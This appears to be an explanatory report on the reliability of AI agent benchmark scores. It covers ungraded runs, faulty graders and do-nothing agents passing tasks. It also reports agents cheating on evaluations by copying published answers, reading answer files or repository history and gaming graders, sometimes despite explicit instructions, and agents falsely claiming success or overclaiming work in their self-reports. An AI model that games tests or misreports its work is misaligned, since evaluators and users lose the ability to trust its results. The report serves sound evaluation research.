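Liu graded the rest by replaying each agent's actions through the benchmark's environment and applying its original reward function. This required no new runs or model calls. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which eliminated the 13-point gap and left the two agents tied. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed because the grader had already scored nearly all of its runs.

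The results for five of the nine models show how unevenly the missing grades had affected them.

| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded | Tool-Calling, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The Generalist scaffold also produced o4-mini's 18% on HAL's leaderboard, compared with 56% for Tool-Calling. In the figures above, which combine that model's low and high reasoning settings, the gap shrinks from 23 points to 3 once every run is graded, so most of the apparent difference between scaffolds came from how often the grader ran.

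Each model's Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 runs, so differences of a few points could be random. The scaffolds also still have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the model's instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

Some of the new passes are also weak evidence of skill. Most of the rise from 0.30 to 0.43 came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On these tasks, TAU-bench's database check passes any run that leaves the data unchanged, including one where the agent looked up a reservation and then gave up. The same is true for Tool-Calling, so the comparison between scaffolds is still fair, but the absolute scores may be too high for both.

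Tasks that require a change to the database are a stricter test, because a run that does nothing fails them. On these tasks, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The gain came from 23 ungraded runs that HAL had recorded as failures, although the agent had made the required change in every one.

Liu checked the method on runs that already had grades. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored grade for all 1,951 runs. Replaying only the agent's actions matched the stored grade in 97% of Tool-Calling runs but 84% of Generalist runs. Nearly all the Generalist mismatches were recorded passes that failed on replay, so the new figure of 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

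HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding. A notice dated 5 October 2026 describes the Generalist scores as a lower bound and warns against comparing them directly with Tool-Calling scores. The Generalist scores had not changed by 3 November.

### The graded fraction

One extra number would have exposed the problem. The *graded fraction* is the share of runs that actually reached the grader:

graded fraction = runs graded / runs started

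Liu proposes that every cell of a leaderboard show the percentage of runs that were graded. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would know that almost half of the runs had no verdict. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* table has no column for this percentage.

An evaluator can compute the fraction of runs that were graded only if the harness records "not graded" separately from "failed". The harness can leave the grade blank until the grader writes one, and store the reason the run stopped in another field. The grader should also write its own log entry when it finishes. The evaluator can then compare the number of those entries with the number of runs started, instead of inferring from leftover actions whether grading took place.

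Grades can be unfair even when the graded fraction is 100%. If the system kills a container halfway through a task, some harnesses will still pass the unfinished work to the grader, which will correctly fail it. The evaluator therefore also needs to count infrastructure errors in all runs, including graded ones.

### When a crash comes from the test machine

Some infrastructure errors are hard to separate from the agent's choices. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic's staff had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that container errors were ending up to 6% of tasks.

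The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount guaranteed to a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic's setup used the recommended amount for both, so the software immediately killed any container that briefly needed more memory. The official leaderboard used a provider that allowed brief overruns.

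The staff then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. The share of runs with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at 1x.

Extra resources had different effects below and above about 3x. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by almost two-thirds, but scores changed so little that the difference could be chance. Most runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it hit the limit.

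When the resource limit went from 3x to none, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites, so beyond 3x the extra resources were making the tasks easier.

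The memory limit could decide which AI model did better on one task, which requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models began by installing a standard set of data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory during installation, before the agent had written any of the solution. Other AI models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions and stayed within the limit.

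The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of 3x met this condition. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

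### Choosing a rule for missing runs

An evaluator who cannot repair or repeat the missing runs has to choose how to report them, and that choice can affect the reported result more than the agent's performance does. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, of which 50 are graded and 30 pass.

- If missing runs count as failures, accuracy is 30/100, or 30%.
- If the evaluator drops them, accuracy is 30/50, or 60%.
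- If the evaluator assumes nothing, accuracy lies between 30% (all 50 missing runs would have failed) and 80% (all would have passed).

In general, if N runs were started, g were graded and s passed, the range is from s/N to (s + N − g)/N. Its width is the fraction of runs that were not graded, here 50 percentage points. The range covers only the uncertainty from missing grades, and random variation between runs adds more.

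The HAL case shows how inaccurate both simple rules can be. If the Generalist's graded fraction of 51% also held on the 41 tasks, dropping the ungraded runs would have given an accuracy of about 59%. Counting them as failures gave 30%, and grading them gave 43%. The ungraded runs passed only about 27% of the time, less than half as often as the graded ones, so the graded runs were not a representative sample. The Generalist's range, 30% to 79%, included Tool-Calling's published score of about 43%, so reporting the range would have shown readers that the data could not rank the two scaffolds.

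The fair rule depends on why the runs are missing.

| Rule | When it is fair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | The agent caused the ending, or the limit is part of the stated test | Blames the agent for faults in the harness or machine |
| Drop | The fault was unrelated to the task, the agent and its progress | Removes hard tasks and raises the score |
| Run again | The cause was outside the agent, and every agent gets the same number of retries | Gives some agents extra chances |
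| Grade the stored result | The agent had finished and its final state survives | Treats unfinished work as final |
| Report the range | Always | May be too wide to rank agents |

Dropping runs requires the strongest assumption, which is that the missing runs are similar to the rest. Even a provider outage that starts at a random time is more likely to interrupt a two-hour run than a two-minute one. If the longer tasks are also harder, the remaining runs will include too many easy tasks and the score will be too high. An evaluator can check for this bias by comparing the missing runs with the rest by task, agent and length.

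Evaluators can avoid the problem by repeating runs, if they repeat only the runs that had a fault outside the agent. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing a task, and the evaluator can't tell crashes from failures and so repeats every run that scored 0. With two attempts, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which error codes justify a retry and how many retries to allow, and should keep the log of the first attempt.

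How to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. An airline choosing an agent should count them as failures, since the customer gets no help whether the agent refuses or fails. Someone testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should report them separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the skill.

### What evaluation software reports

Readers can check these choices only if evaluators disclose them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for testing or training language models and agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed to complete, hit errors or been skipped.

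The researchers sorted the code by how well it disclosed these failures. In 11 cases, the code included serious failures in the main score without any indication. In 31, it dropped failures without showing a count, and in 9 it logged them somewhere other than beside the score. The total is 51 because one of the 50 repositories has two code paths that behave differently. TAU-bench's own code is in the group of 31. Inspect is in the group of 9 because it shows errors for each run by default but gives no count by type if the user sets it to continue past them. They chose the repositories to cover several kinds of software, so these counts do not estimate how common the problem is in general.

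The same event on the same benchmark can also count differently depending on the harness. If a container times out partway through the tests on SWE-bench, the official harness counts a failure. The *verifiers* harness may retry and record a pass. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent can leave the run out of the submitted results, which reduces the total by one. None of the four prints a count showing which of these happened.

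Masters and colleagues measured the effect on two public sets of results from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 repair tasks. Both sets came from the same version of GPT-4o, one with the scaffold SWE-agent and the other with Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no code change for 50 tasks, compared with 4 for Agentless. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures and by 13.3 points when only submitted changes counted, so the rule for missing runs accounted for 2.3 points of the gap.

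The order stayed the same because the gap was large, but the same numbers of missing submissions could reverse the order of two agents with closer scores. Suppose agent A solves 225 of the 500 tasks with 50 submissions missing, and agent B solves 235 with 4 missing. B leads 47% to 45% if the evaluator counts missing submissions as failures, but A leads 50% to 47.4% if the evaluator drops them.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a *rollout card* with each score ("rollout" is another word for a run). The card contains the full record of the runs, the rule used to score them, and a *drops manifest* (a list of the data left out of the calculation). Evaluators can still choose the most flattering rule, but readers can apply a different one to the same runs and see how the choice affects the score.

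Other reporting rules can change results even when no grade is missing. Masters and colleagues used stored τ-bench runs to compare a grader that checks the final database with graders that check the agent's tool calls against the reference solution. Changing the grader moved scores by as much as 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the runs being graded were the same.

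## Checking that a pass means success and a fail means failure

When two graders give the same run different grades, at least one of them is wrong. A *false fail* is a run in which the agent completed the task but scored 0, and a *false pass* is a run in which the agent scored 1 without completing it. Neither produces an error message, so evaluators find them by testing the grader on runs they already know succeeded or failed, and by reading transcripts.

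*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task, so a wrong reference solution violates it. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so an answer file that the agent can access violates it.

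### Faults in half of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues looked for false fails on TAU-bench Airline in the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often than the weaker ones. More capable agents should do better on a sound task, so a task where they seem to do worse is worth checking.

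These suspicious tasks helped the researchers write a rubric for two AI judges. For each failed run, the judges read the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key, and worked through three questions:

1. Did the agent clearly break the written policy? If so, the agent is at fault.
2. Did the agent ignore something the user clearly asked for? If so, the agent is again at fault.
3. Does the answer key contradict the policy or the tool results, or does it accept only one of several reasonable readings of the instructions? If so, the task is at fault.

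The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

| Fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution contradicts the policy | 9 | It changes a destination, or cancels a basic economy booking that meets no condition for cancellation |
| The simulated user's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They leave out the payment method, or never define a "wasted" certificate |
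| The database, a tool or the grader has an error | 8 | The cabin upgrade tool changes only the price, or a type error makes the grader reject correct cancellations |

A test can also reward a careless agent when its reference solution contradicts the policy. If the reference solution cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow agents to cancel, an agent that cancels on request passes and one that follows the policy fails.

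Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. An average of 20.8% over all 50 tasks means 10.4 tasks passed on every attempt, and 40.0% over the remaining 25 means 10. The faulty tasks therefore accounted for only 0.4 of the 10.4, which is a pass^5 of 1.6% on those 25 tasks.

Removing tasks changes what the score measures, so the 40.0% is not simply a corrected version of the 20.8%. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated user has instructions to push for something the policy forbids, so more than half of the new score depends on how well the agent refuses. The researchers also used a low success rate as one of their warning signs of a faulty task, and removing the hardest tasks raises scores even if nothing is wrong with them. The check by hand protects against this only if the reviewers judge correctly.

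Reviewers do not fully agree on which tasks are faulty. Researchers at Amazon had separately examined the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The share of faulty tasks in the benchmark is 40% if only tasks flagged by both groups count, and 58% if tasks flagged by either group count.

Fails that are scored correctly can also differ in ways that matter to an airline. On the 13 tasks with a pushy user, Kirgis and colleagues measured how often the user got each agent to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo granted these requests roughly four times as often.

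### Scoring errors on other benchmarks

A single grading error can affect many tasks at once. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's general suite of agent tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, the accepted ranges for numerical answers were too narrow, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

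Both benchmarks' maintainers have since made corrections. According to a notice on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Opus 4.5 did far better with a different scaffold, especially after manual scoring fixed a few grading errors. The notice declares the benchmark solved. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from the suite it uses to estimate how long a task agents can handle, and updated 53 others. It generally did so because a task had a confusing description, was easy to exploit or had a scoring error.

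Rejecting correct answers lowers the scores of strong agents most. Suppose a grader rejects correct answers on 10 tasks out of 100, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. An agent that can solve 20 tasks loses about 2 points, so about 2 of its 82 recorded failures are false. An agent that can solve 90 loses 9 points, and 9 of its 19 recorded failures are false. As agents improve, grading errors therefore account for a growing share of their recorded failures.

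### Passing by doing nothing

TAU-bench Airline also has false passes. In 19 of its 50 tasks (38%), the customer wants something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks, because the correct result is an unchanged database. That agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

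The comparison looks worse for pass^5. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way on every attempt, so its pass^5 should also be 38%. That is nearly double the 20.8% average that Kirgis and colleagues measured for 13 real agents. The top score on HAL's leaderboard, 56%, is only nine tasks above the do-nothing agent's score.

An agent may still deserve some or all of those 38 points. For example, an agent that looks up the booking, finds that it is non-refundable and explains the refusal deserves its pass. An idle agent would get the same grade, but you can tell the two runs apart from the tool calls and messages in the transcript.

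Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had limitations in reporting. For eight, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the flaws.

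| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can reach and change the tests | A score of 100% is possible without solving any task |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
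| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The KernelBench figure describes an error in real results, because it comes from re-examining code that had already passed. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could get by exploiting the fault, but an evaluator would have to read transcripts to find out whether any agent did so.

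### Passes that break the rules

To measure how often agents break the rules and still pass, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined passes on both versions of TAU-bench by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four attempts per task. An AI judge marked each run on six points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were true
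- whether it had really done what it claimed to have done
- whether the data it reported matched the tool results
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

The researchers multiplied the benchmark's grade by the six marks, each 0 or 1, so a single violation turned a pass into a fail. Between 27% and 78% of the original passes failed this stricter test. The airline results were as follows:

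| Model | Pass rate | Pass rate with the six checks | pass^4 | pass^4 with the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The checks also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi on the shop tasks. Mistral led 68% to 61% on the benchmark's own grades, but Kimi led 27% to 16% after the checks.

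People reviewed all 131 airline passes that the judge had rejected and confirmed about 94% of the rejections. But the method treats a misstated rule and a forbidden cancellation alike, though an airline would care much more about the cancellation. Among the violations in GPT-5's airline passes, 35% were actions that broke policy and 30% were false statements about the policy.

Some of the rejected passes may be due to errors in the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues found nine airline tasks in which the reference solution breaks the policy, so an agent can pass only by breaking it too. Cao and colleagues also found runs that passed by accident. The simulated user sometimes confirmed an action and issued its stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before the agent could act.

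### Software tests that are too weak or too strict

On SWE-bench, an agent repairs a fault in an open-source program, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. Most of these tests were written by the people who first fixed the fault, to check their own solution. If the agent solves the problem differently, the tests can pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong solutions that had passed the existing tests. Their program uses a language model to find the relevant part of the code and write additional tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. It then runs the new tests on the original human fix and the agent's fix. If the fixes behave differently, two of the researchers examine the code and decide whether the existing tests were inadequate.

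In one task, an agent had to fix a curve-fitting function so that it could handle missing values. The agent's fix passed the original test, which removed values from both inputs at once. An additional test showed that the function still stopped with an error when only one input had a missing value.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, two subsets of the benchmark. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing fixes in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong.

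Part of the problem was in the grader's log reader rather than the tests. SWE-bench uses text patterns to extract each test's name and result from the test log, and the patterns failed when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting the reader alone revealed 64 wrong passes in Lite and 79 in Verified. With both corrections, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong passes. Ranks changed for 18 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 on Verified (24.4%), where the top two entries became tied.

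OpenAI found the opposite error on the same benchmark. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. On 23 February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, based on two findings, one about false fails and one about false passes.

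To check for false fails, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had not asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

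The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which its model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed all of these and solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The false passes came from training data that included the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a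 model had seen in training. It did not estimate how many points this had added to any score.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorization. Some evaluators still use SWE-bench Verified with a warning. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers.

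### Answers found during the run

An agent that never saw the answer in training may still find it during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found in HAL's logs that agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face and taken the answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to reproduce a figure from a research paper by running the code, but instead read files that were already in the folder. They also cite cases on SWE-bench in which agents looked through the repository's history, which included later versions of the code with the bug fixed.

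Sometimes the evaluator's own software gives the agent the answer. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues originally ran TAU-bench Airline with a third scaffold, whose prompt included worked examples. Automated log analysis showed that this scaffold leaked benchmark data to the agent, so they excluded its results, but they had already paid for the runs.

Evaluators usually call taking such shortcuts *cheating*. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. They, writing from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish two forms. In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic check without doing the intended task,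 for example by disabling the part of a program that reports the error.

Under this definition, an agent can cheat without knowing it. NIST does not limit the term to agents that break an explicit rule, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses it without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The definition suits a check on scores because a pass from a copied answer is equally uninformative whether or not the rules forbade copying.

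### Why audits of cheating disagree

Published rates of cheating differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even on one benchmark, Cybench. Its exercises come from computer security competitions, and the agent must break into a system or solve a puzzle to obtain a secret string. Many competitors have posted solutions online.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), at the security company Dreadnode, report the highest rate in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 medium-difficulty exercises, each under three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 transcripts. An AI judge read each transcript and a program searched it for suspicious patterns. The judge reconsidered any case where the two disagreed, and a person settled those still unresolved.

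With no instruction about cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but 78 of those passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Excluding them lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. The distortion was largest for GPT-5.4, which passed ten exercises but only two without any sign of cheating.

The lower figure may understate what the agents could have done honestly, because an agent that searches for a published solution may have been able to solve the exercise alone. When the researchers told the agents to solve the exercises legitimately, the clean pass rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Each model attempted each exercise once per version of the instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four exercises, well below Claude Opus 4.8's gain of 12 clean passes.

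Instructions against cheating did not eliminate it. Under the strictest version, which threatened automatic failure, 11 of 185 passes still involved cheating. Web searches for solutions became much rarer, but attempts to read the answer from the test's own files did not.

CAISI and the Meerkat study found far less cheating on the same benchmark. The Meerkat figures here are as Kouremetis and colleagues report them.

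| Audit of Cybench | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Passes obtained by cheating, as a share of all logs | 0.3% (lower bound) |
| Meerkat | Passes obtained by cheating, as a share of passes | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Passes with any sign of cheating, as a share of passes | 37.1% (78 of 210) |

The audits divide by different totals, but this explains only part of the difference. Cheated passes make up 15.4% of all runs in the Dreadnode audit, still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

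The different definitions of cheating probably explain more of the gap in rates. CAISI counted a run only if a person had confirmed that cheating produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the exercise or the competition, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the exercise itself. CAISI's rates would also have been higher if it had counted attempts, because every model in its logs tried to guess the secret string on at least one exercise, and no guess succeeded.

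CAISI and Dreadnode also studied different agents with different tools. CAISI searched old logs, mostly from earlier models, and found successful lookups only by o3 and GPT-5. Its agents could reach the internet through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had a web search tool and baseline instructions that did not discourage using it.

The rates may also differ because of how cheating was detected. Kouremetis and colleagues added the pattern search after they noticed that their AI judge missed evidence deep in transcripts of more than 100 messages. CAISI's staff reviewed the cases their tool flagged, but acknowledge that it may have missed others. Until someone applies both definitions and both detection methods to the same transcripts, these explanations can't be separated, and neither 0.3% nor 37% can be treated as the general rate of cheating.

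How evaluators score detected cheating can affect results more than any difference between agents. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers the larger figure outside the range its test can measure reliably.

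### A procedure for checking grades

An evaluator can catch many wrong grades with two *control agents*, whose correct results are known in advance, and a limited amount of reading.

1. Run an agent that does nothing and list every task it passes. On those tasks, a pass is not evidence of skill unless the transcript shows that the agent looked up the facts and had a reason to refuse.
2. Run the reference solution through the agent's own tools and the normal grader. If it fails, the grader, a tool or the environment has a fault.
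3. Read the runs in which strong agents fail tasks that weak agents pass, and look at any task that all agents fail.
4. Read a sample of each agent's passes, and look for answers from outside the task, changes to the tests and broken rules. Also investigate any task that is suspiciously easy. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut in the security benchmark CVE-Bench because agents kept passing one type of attack. Closing it cut success rates by 10%.
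5. Have two people judge each suspicious task without knowing how its removal would affect the ranking, and record their reasons.
6. Publish the original score and a second score on the cleaned set, with a list of the removed tasks and the do-nothing agent's score on both sets.

Neither control replaces the reading. On TAU-bench, the reference solution passes the database check even when it breaks the policy, because the grader compares the solution with itself. Step 2 would therefore have missed the nine contradictions with the policy. Running the do-nothing agent cannot reveal copied answers.

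The second score can change which agent looks better. Suppose 25 of 50 tasks are faulty, and two agents get the following results.

| | Sound tasks passed | Faulty tasks passed | Original score | Cleaned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 17 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 56% | 68% |
| Agent B | 20 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 52% | 80% |

Agent A leads on the original score because it passes more of the faulty tasks, perhaps by breaking the policy whenever the reference solution does. On the cleaned set, agent B leads by 12 points, but each task is worth 4 points instead of 2, so chance has a larger effect.

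Repairing a task is better than removing it, because removal narrows what the benchmark tests. If only the reference solution or the grader was wrong, the evaluator can correct it and regrade the stored runs. If the agent saw wrong data or the simulated user had ambiguous instructions, the evaluator needs new runs, because the conversation might have gone differently without the error.

### Are the logs really necessary?

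Some critics argue that the remedy for inaccurate grades is a better benchmark, and that nobody would need to read logs if the tasks, tests and environment were sound. Much of the evidence above supports the first claim. Running a do-nothing agent exposes false passes without anyone reading a transcript, and blocking access to published answers prevents copying more reliably than instructions do.

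Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot anticipate every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports them. It was an improved version of a flawed benchmark, and experts had reviewed each problem three times, but OpenAI still found serious flaws in 82 tasks after watching models fail them. Its replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has problems too. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis in which 18% to 25% of Claude Opus models' passes on it relied on the repository's history. Better design reduces how much of the logs people need to read, but designers often learn what to fix by reading them.

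Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that a success by an unforeseen route still counts because users care about results. They argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so its successes should carry over to other settings. An agent that repairs a fault by copying the fix from a future version of the code has shown that it can search, but not that it can repair the fault itself. A programmer with a new fault has no future version to copy from.

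The objection is stronger when an agent could take the same route in real use. In one of CAISI's security tests, agents were supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw, but some overwhelmed it with traffic instead. Those passes are false if the score is meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws, but true if it is meant to show whether an agent could take such a server offline.

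## Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

When a grader is missing or faulty, an evaluator can fall back on the agent's *self-report*, its own account of what it did, which almost every log contains. Companies that run agents for real customers may have little else, because nobody writes a reference solution for a live request.

The most familiar self-report is the final message, such as "Your reservation has been cancelled." Some scaffolds also have the agent fill in a status field with "success" or "fail", which looks like a grade once exported to a table. Coding agents write summaries of the files they changed or reviewed. An agent may state its confidence as a percentage, which a program can then average. An agent that hands part of a job to another agent (a *subagent*) often receives a written report without the tool results behind it. Self-reports can also affect a metric indirectly,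 since the transcript an AI judge reads includes the agent's claims.

### False success, overclaiming and silent omission

A self-report can mislead in several ways, and detecting each one requires different evidence. The examples below are variations on Mia Li's flight change.

| Fault | What the agent does | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Reports that it completed the task in a run that failed | The final state, usually through the grade | It confirms a new flight, but the database has no new booking |
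| Overclaiming | Reports work that it did not do | The record of tool calls and results | It says it compared every flight that day, but it never searched for any |
| Silent omission | Skips part of the requested work and does not mention it | The request, the tool record and the whole report | Asked for the cheapest flight, it looks only at direct ones and recommends one |

An agent can commit one of these faults without the others. If it makes the right changes but describes a search it never ran, it passes the task but still overclaims. If it cancels reservation JK9O19 and says so, but the reference solution also requires a new booking, an evaluator may record a false success even though the agent's message is true.

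*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as a conflict between an agent's final response and evidence the agent already had. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intent or judging the quality of its work.

### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success on two benchmarks, τ²-bench (the successor to TAU-bench) and AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping.

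For τ²-bench, Advani collected 9,876 public transcripts from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 passed and 1,730 failed. A program then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message:

- If the message contained a phrase of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", the program labelled the run a false success.
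- If it contained a phrase of failure or handover, such as "I cannot", "transferred to a human" or "shall I proceed", the program labelled the run an honest failure.
- If it contained both kinds of phrase or neither, the program labelled the run ambiguous.

The program labeled 616 failed runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. To validate the labels, human reviewers read 100 transcripts from each of the first two groups and saw the program's label only after choosing their own. They agreed with the program on 91.5%. GPT-5, given the same transcripts and definitions, agreed with the reviewers on only 83.5%. The validation left out the ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of the failures and are probably the hardest to label.

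Agents claimed success in 45% of failed runs on the airline tasks and 48% of failed runs on the shop tasks. The airline figure would be 62% if every ambiguous message were counted as a claim of success. About one in five airline runs failed, so agents falsely claimed success in roughly one in ten airline runs.

On telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. In these tasks, the simulated user can also check the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to catch during the conversation. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain where the user could do this and it had just 15 false successes.

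The rate also varied by model, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A model with a high rate can still mislead few customers if it seldom fails.

### A status field that never said "fail"

AppWorld agents end a task by writing a status to a database, so an evaluator can identify claims of success without interpreting what the agent wrote in prose. Advani used 8,190 public transcripts from four scaffolds and four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder.

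| Scaffold | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react` | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| `plan_exec` | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| `full_code_refl` | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| `ipfuncall` | 790 | 161 | 219 |

The first two scaffolds wrote "success" whenever a run finished, whether or not the agent had done the task. Every failed run of these scaffolds that had a status would therefore count as a false success, and their false-success rate would be 100% no matter how well the agents judged their own work.

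Advani therefore excluded those two scaffolds, along with runs that had no status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that remained.

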